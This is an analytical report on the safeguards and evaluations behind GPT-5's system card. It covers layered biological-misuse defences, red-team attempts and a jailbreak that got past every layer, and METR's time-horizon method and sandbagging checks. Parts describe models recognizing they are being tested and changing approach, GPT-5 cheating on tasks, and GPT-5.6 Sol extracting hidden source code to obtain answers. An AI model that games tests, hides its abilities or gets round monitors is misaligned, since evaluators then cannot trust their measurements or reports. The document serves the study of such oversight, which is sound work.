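OpenAI expects that an attacker would need to question the model persistently for weeks or months to cause severe biological harm. It therefore combined several layers of protection, so that a person who got past one would still face the others.

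- **Model training.** OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to avoid detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. On dual-use questions the model can still give a safe, general answer.
- **Monitoring.** A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model judges whether the content is dangerous and can block it. The system covers user messages, the model's use of tools and its final answers.
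- **Account enforcement.** Automated systems and human reviewers look for users who seek help with biological threats. OpenAI can ban them and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

GPT-5 was also the first model rated High for biology that OpenAI offered through its API. When a dangerous request comes through the API, OpenAI may not know whether it came from the developer or from one of the developer's customers. OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each customer. If dangerous requests recur, it may cut off developers who decline to use the identifier.

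On difficult prompts written by biologists, gpt-5-thinking responded safely 92.1% of the time, up from 82.9% for o3. The classifier caught 96.0% of biology conversations, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard test. If the layers failed independently of one another, the share of such prompts that produced a harmful answer and got it past the monitors would be:

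(1 − 0.921) × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%

This is a rough illustration. The monitor's test cases included some that an earlier version had missed, so the monitor may do better on ordinary cases. But a determined attacker would look for prompts that defeat every layer at once, so the layers' failures would not be independent.

The monitoring figures also predate GPT-5. OpenAI reused ChatGPT agent's monitors unchanged and reprinted their July results without retesting them, even though the monitors now had to judge answers from a different model. Outside attackers tested a prototype of the monitoring with GPT-5, which partly makes up for the lack of retesting.

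A later case shows why each layer needs fresh testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, unlike earlier models, an early variant of Astra rarely refused a set of hazardous requests when the monitors were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them.

### What outside attackers found

In one exercise, 19 people with doctorates in biology tried to get around the safeguards through the API. They filed 46 reports in about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that three reports contained specific information of practical use for biological weapons and that the monitor would have blocked all three.

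Gray Swan ran a larger exercise, in which testers succeeded in 277 of 28,367 attempts (0.98%). OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. It attributed the other two to grading errors. The low success rate offers little protection on its own, because someone who made 100 attempts, each with an independent 0.98% chance, would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The monitor and the threat of a ban matter more, and in this exercise the system blocked testers every four messages on average.

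FAR.AI, a safety research group, spent 80 hours testing the system and found no attack that got past every layer of safeguards and still produced high-quality answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak that got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching this jailbreak when it published the system card. The institute had confidential information about the safeguards that an ordinary attacker would not have, and OpenAI expected that anyone developing the same attack would trigger many warnings and eventually be banned.

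That makes account bans an important part of the argument, but they have the least published evidence of any layer. In July, OpenAI sent two days of testers' traffic through its review process and banned all the active accounts. This showed that reviewers could spot people who were attacking the system openly. *ChatGPT Agent* predicted that banned users would return under other names, and the test did not show whether they could. OpenAI says it has measures against repeat offenders but gives no figures for how well they work.

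The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GPT-5, but the card includes none of its findings. After the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make the model answer ten dangerous questions without alerting the monitors.

### The missing novice test

Users could also collect dangerous information in small pieces, each harmless by itself. OpenAI considers this risk low because novices gained no significant help in a "novice uplift safeguard test". The card mentions this test in only one sentence, which doesn't describe the participants, the task or the results, or specify which model they used.

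The card for ChatGPT agent does describe a test of this kind. OpenAI recruited contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology and gave each two one-hour quizzes about producing anthrax or the toxin abrin. They took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources, and the other with those resources plus ChatGPT agent.

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
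|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and found none, so a moderate effect remains possible. On the abrin quiz, the difference was 5.8 points with a combined margin of error of about 9, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of nearly 15. The participants also used the product with its safeguards on, so the result cannot separate the limits of the model's knowledge from the effect of the safeguards.

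*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) later reported a much larger effect. Novices with language models did better on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts.

Even that does not show that a novice could make a weapon. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points to the large gap between describing a biological threat and producing one, especially for people without experience. Producing one takes hands-on laboratory skill, which OpenAI's quizzes and benchmarks of GPT-5 did not measure.

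## What did METR conclude, and how far can its estimate be trusted?

METR concluded that gpt-5-thinking was too weak to cause a catastrophe by acting on its own, which fits the modest scores in OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement. METR relied on an estimate of how long a software task the model could complete, a search of the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, and assurances from OpenAI. METR's later revisions put the task-length estimate closer to three hours than two, still far below the level that would worry METR. The assurances are much harder for outsiders to check.

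### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they try to finish self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. The suite used for the GPT-5 result had 170 tasks, ranging from tiny software actions to 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

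METR then runs the model on each of the same tasks several times, using software that lets the model execute commands and see the results. Each attempt passes or fails, and METR fails any attempt in which the model clearly cheated.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so the step from 5 to 10 minutes is as large as the step from 5 to 10 hours. In a March 2026 note on the method, METR gives a formula equivalent to this one:

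probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half.

### What the GPT-5 estimate means

The estimate in OpenAI's system card is about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The figure for OpenAI o3 was 1 hour 30 minutes. METR's November 2025 report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes. It gives GPT-5's 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five, as 26 minutes.

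Those two points determine the curve. With h at 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, β is ln 4 / ln(137/26), or about 0.83. The curve then predicts 67% success on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks. It predicts 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute, but METR does not report horizons at that level because measuring them would take many more short tasks.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take human experts, not by how long the model runs. METR explains in its web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. GPT-5's chance of success also varies among tasks of about two hours, rather than being 50% on each. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third,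 and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also come from people who are new to the problem. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, but someone who already knew the project might finish the same work much sooner. And the tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

GPT-5's result surprised few people who followed the trend. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had predicted 2 hours 48 minutes, well inside METR's interval. METR had earlier found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The rise from 90 to 135 minutes in the 113 days between the releases of o3 and GPT-5 implies a doubling time of a little over six months. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* treated the lack of unusually fast progress in 2025 as a reason to push back the expected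 date of full automation of AI research. The post argued that most scenarios in which this happens before 2028 would now require a fairly large breakthrough.

### From two-hour tasks to catastrophic risk

METR reached four tentative conclusions:

- gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold.
- It was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers strategically about its abilities, or to sabotage AI development.
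- It was unlikely to be capable of rogue replication.
- These judgements held with some margin, and would probably still hold after a further improvement no larger than the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

A time horizon is not itself a measure of catastrophic risk, so METR needs an argument to connect the two, which it set out in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. The part about research speed depends on how much work people would still have to do. If reviewing and correcting an AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken, the speed-up stays below tenfold however fast the AI writes. A tenfold gain would therefore need close to full automation with very little oversight, which is implausible for a model that fails many day-long tasks.

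METR also had evidence that benchmark scores overstate practical value. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomized trial METR ran with experienced open-source developers. With AI tools, the developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, before GPT-5, so it supports the general caution about benchmarks better than any claim about GPT-5.

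METR considers rogue replication harder still, because the AI would have to acquire and defend resources while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems still made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

AI can change the pace of research considerably before researchers reach the threshold of working ten times faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's November 2026 finding that capabilities at Anthropic, a rival developer, were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This figure is not directly comparable to the tenfold threshold because it measures how quickly a company's models improve, not how quickly its researchers work.

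METR later found a flaw in how it had defined its margin for further development. It had said risk would stay low as long as the next improvement was no larger than the last, which is nearly circular because a forecast has to predict the size of the next improvement. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, it switched to a fixed period of six months. Extrapolating aggressively from past growth, it estimated that OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of at most about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It then allowed for up to 20 hours, which it still considered too low for catastrophic risk.

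By March 2026, METR had measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, close to the first of those limits. This does not strictly test the forecast, because the model came from another company and METR had revised its set of tasks, but it suggests that METR was right to plan for much faster growth than the long-term trend.

### Could GPT-5 have hidden its abilities?

If a model deliberately fails tasks (sandbagging), its measured time horizon will be too short. METR used a monitor based on o4-mini to check 789 runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. The check had some ability to detect misbehaviour, since AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. But a model hiding its abilities might be more careful about what it wrote.

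METR's staff also read some of the reasoning themselves. They found that gpt-5-thinking recognized tests, as it did in Apollo Research's scenarios, and sometimes changed its approach to suit the kind of test. It correctly named METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge in one run but guessed the wrong test or organization in others. "Fix Embedding" belongs to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR has made public, so the model may have read about it in training.

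METR accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined its tests, which had no rigorous countermeasures. It thought gpt-5-thinking could not have done so consistently without being caught, because that would take an unlikely jump in ability. This reasoning risks being circular, since it relies on the tests to establish that the model is weak and then on that weakness to establish that the tests are sound. METR therefore needed evidence from outside its own tests, which OpenAI provided.

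METR sent OpenAI what it called an assurance checklist. OpenAI replied that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or put direct pressure on the model in training to hide misaligned reasoning. It said it knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance, and that METR's measurements matched what it would expect from the growth in computing power used for training.

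If any of OpenAI's answers were false, METR's results could be misleading in a way that METR would struggle to detect. When METR used a similar list for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it wrote that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and assumed they were true. One of OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 later gained some support. OpenAI had said it saw no particular reason to expect the model's reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR assumed, and in its April 2026 tests, gpt-5-thinking was easier to monitor than o3 on average.

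Beth Barnes, METR's founder, welcomed the improved access. METR said the background information gave it much more confidence than it had in its earlier pre-release evaluations. Mowshowitz worried that future models might sandbag. METR expected to need much more rigorous methods as models approached dangerous levels, possibly including further training to bring out hidden abilities.

### How later revisions changed the estimate

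METR has since changed both the tasks and the statistics. Most of the changes raise GPT-5's figure.

| Version of the estimate | GPT-5's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| System card, August 2025 | 2h 15m | 1h 5m to 4h 30m |
| Original suite without seven faulty tasks | about 2h 55m | not given |
| Expanded suite, January 2026 | 3h 34m | 1h 57m to 8h |
| Expanded suite with the largest possible March 2026 correction | about 2h 51m | not given |

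The second row comes from a check METR made in November 2025. Some tasks were ambiguous or required tools the agent lacked, so failing them revealed little about the model. Removing seven of these tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%. METR warned that this method is biased upwards, because METR looked for faults only in tasks that a model had failed. It was also confident that GPT-5's consistent failure on at least seven other tasks reflected real limits of the model.

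In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks, having added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimate rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The estimate for o3 rose 29%, so GPT-5's lead over o3 grew. GPT-5's new estimate lies inside the old interval, but the size of the change shows how much a time horizon depends on the choice of tasks.

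METR then found a mistake in its curve fitting, which it corrected on 3 March 2026. The software had penalized steep curves. Statisticians often use such penalties, known as regularization, to stop a curve from following random noise, but this one made every curve too flat. Because a strong model passes most of the tasks, flattening its curve moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would leave GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 51 minutes.

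The interval remains wide because few tasks fall near the estimate. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours. METR's interval partly accounts for this shortage, because METR calculates it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and refitting the curve. But resampling cannot show how the estimate would change if the suite included other kinds of task. The shortage matters less when comparing models, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's estimate in the same direction. The finding that GPT-5 outperformed o3 is therefore more certain than the estimate of either model's horizon.

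The figures for how long tasks take humans are also imprecise. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise had little effect on 50% horizons for GPT-5 and earlier models, but it tends to make 80% horizons too short.

There is another reason to treat GPT-5's 26-minute figure with care. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 26 AI models with more flexible curves and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Where difficulty barely changes with length, a small change in a model's success rate can change its estimated horizon a lot. Their method changed the 50% estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, well below GPT-5's.

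### Why the method broke down for later models

GPT-5 was within the range that METR's tasks could measure. To find the top of that range, METR imagined an agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. On the original suite, this agent would have had a horizon of about 10 hours, more than four times GPT-5's.

Newer models soon exceeded that range. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost all of it. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. With so little data on long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the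 curve.

Cheating caused a separate problem in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR got three very different results depending on how it treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
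|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success had raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seven months earlier, only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it had to rely on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

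METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the 16-hour limit applies to the older suite. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of them useful.

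### Late access and OpenAI's right of review

METR tested GPT-5 shortly before its release, but the dangers it was looking for could arise earlier if a company used a model to speed up its own research or a thief stole it. METR acknowledged that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, made a related point about stronger models that developers had not released. An evaluation of GPT-5 could cover those models only if they fell within the margin it allowed for further development. In its next OpenAI report, METR accounted for earlier risks by assuming that the company might have been using a similarly capable model internally 60 days before release.

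In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR also explained that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

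The GPT-5 report had been through a similar review. METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions in comments on LessWrong: details and wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers cannot check this themselves, and the missing checklist details concern the evidence that is hardest to verify.

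By November 2026 METR had obtained clearer terms from Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.
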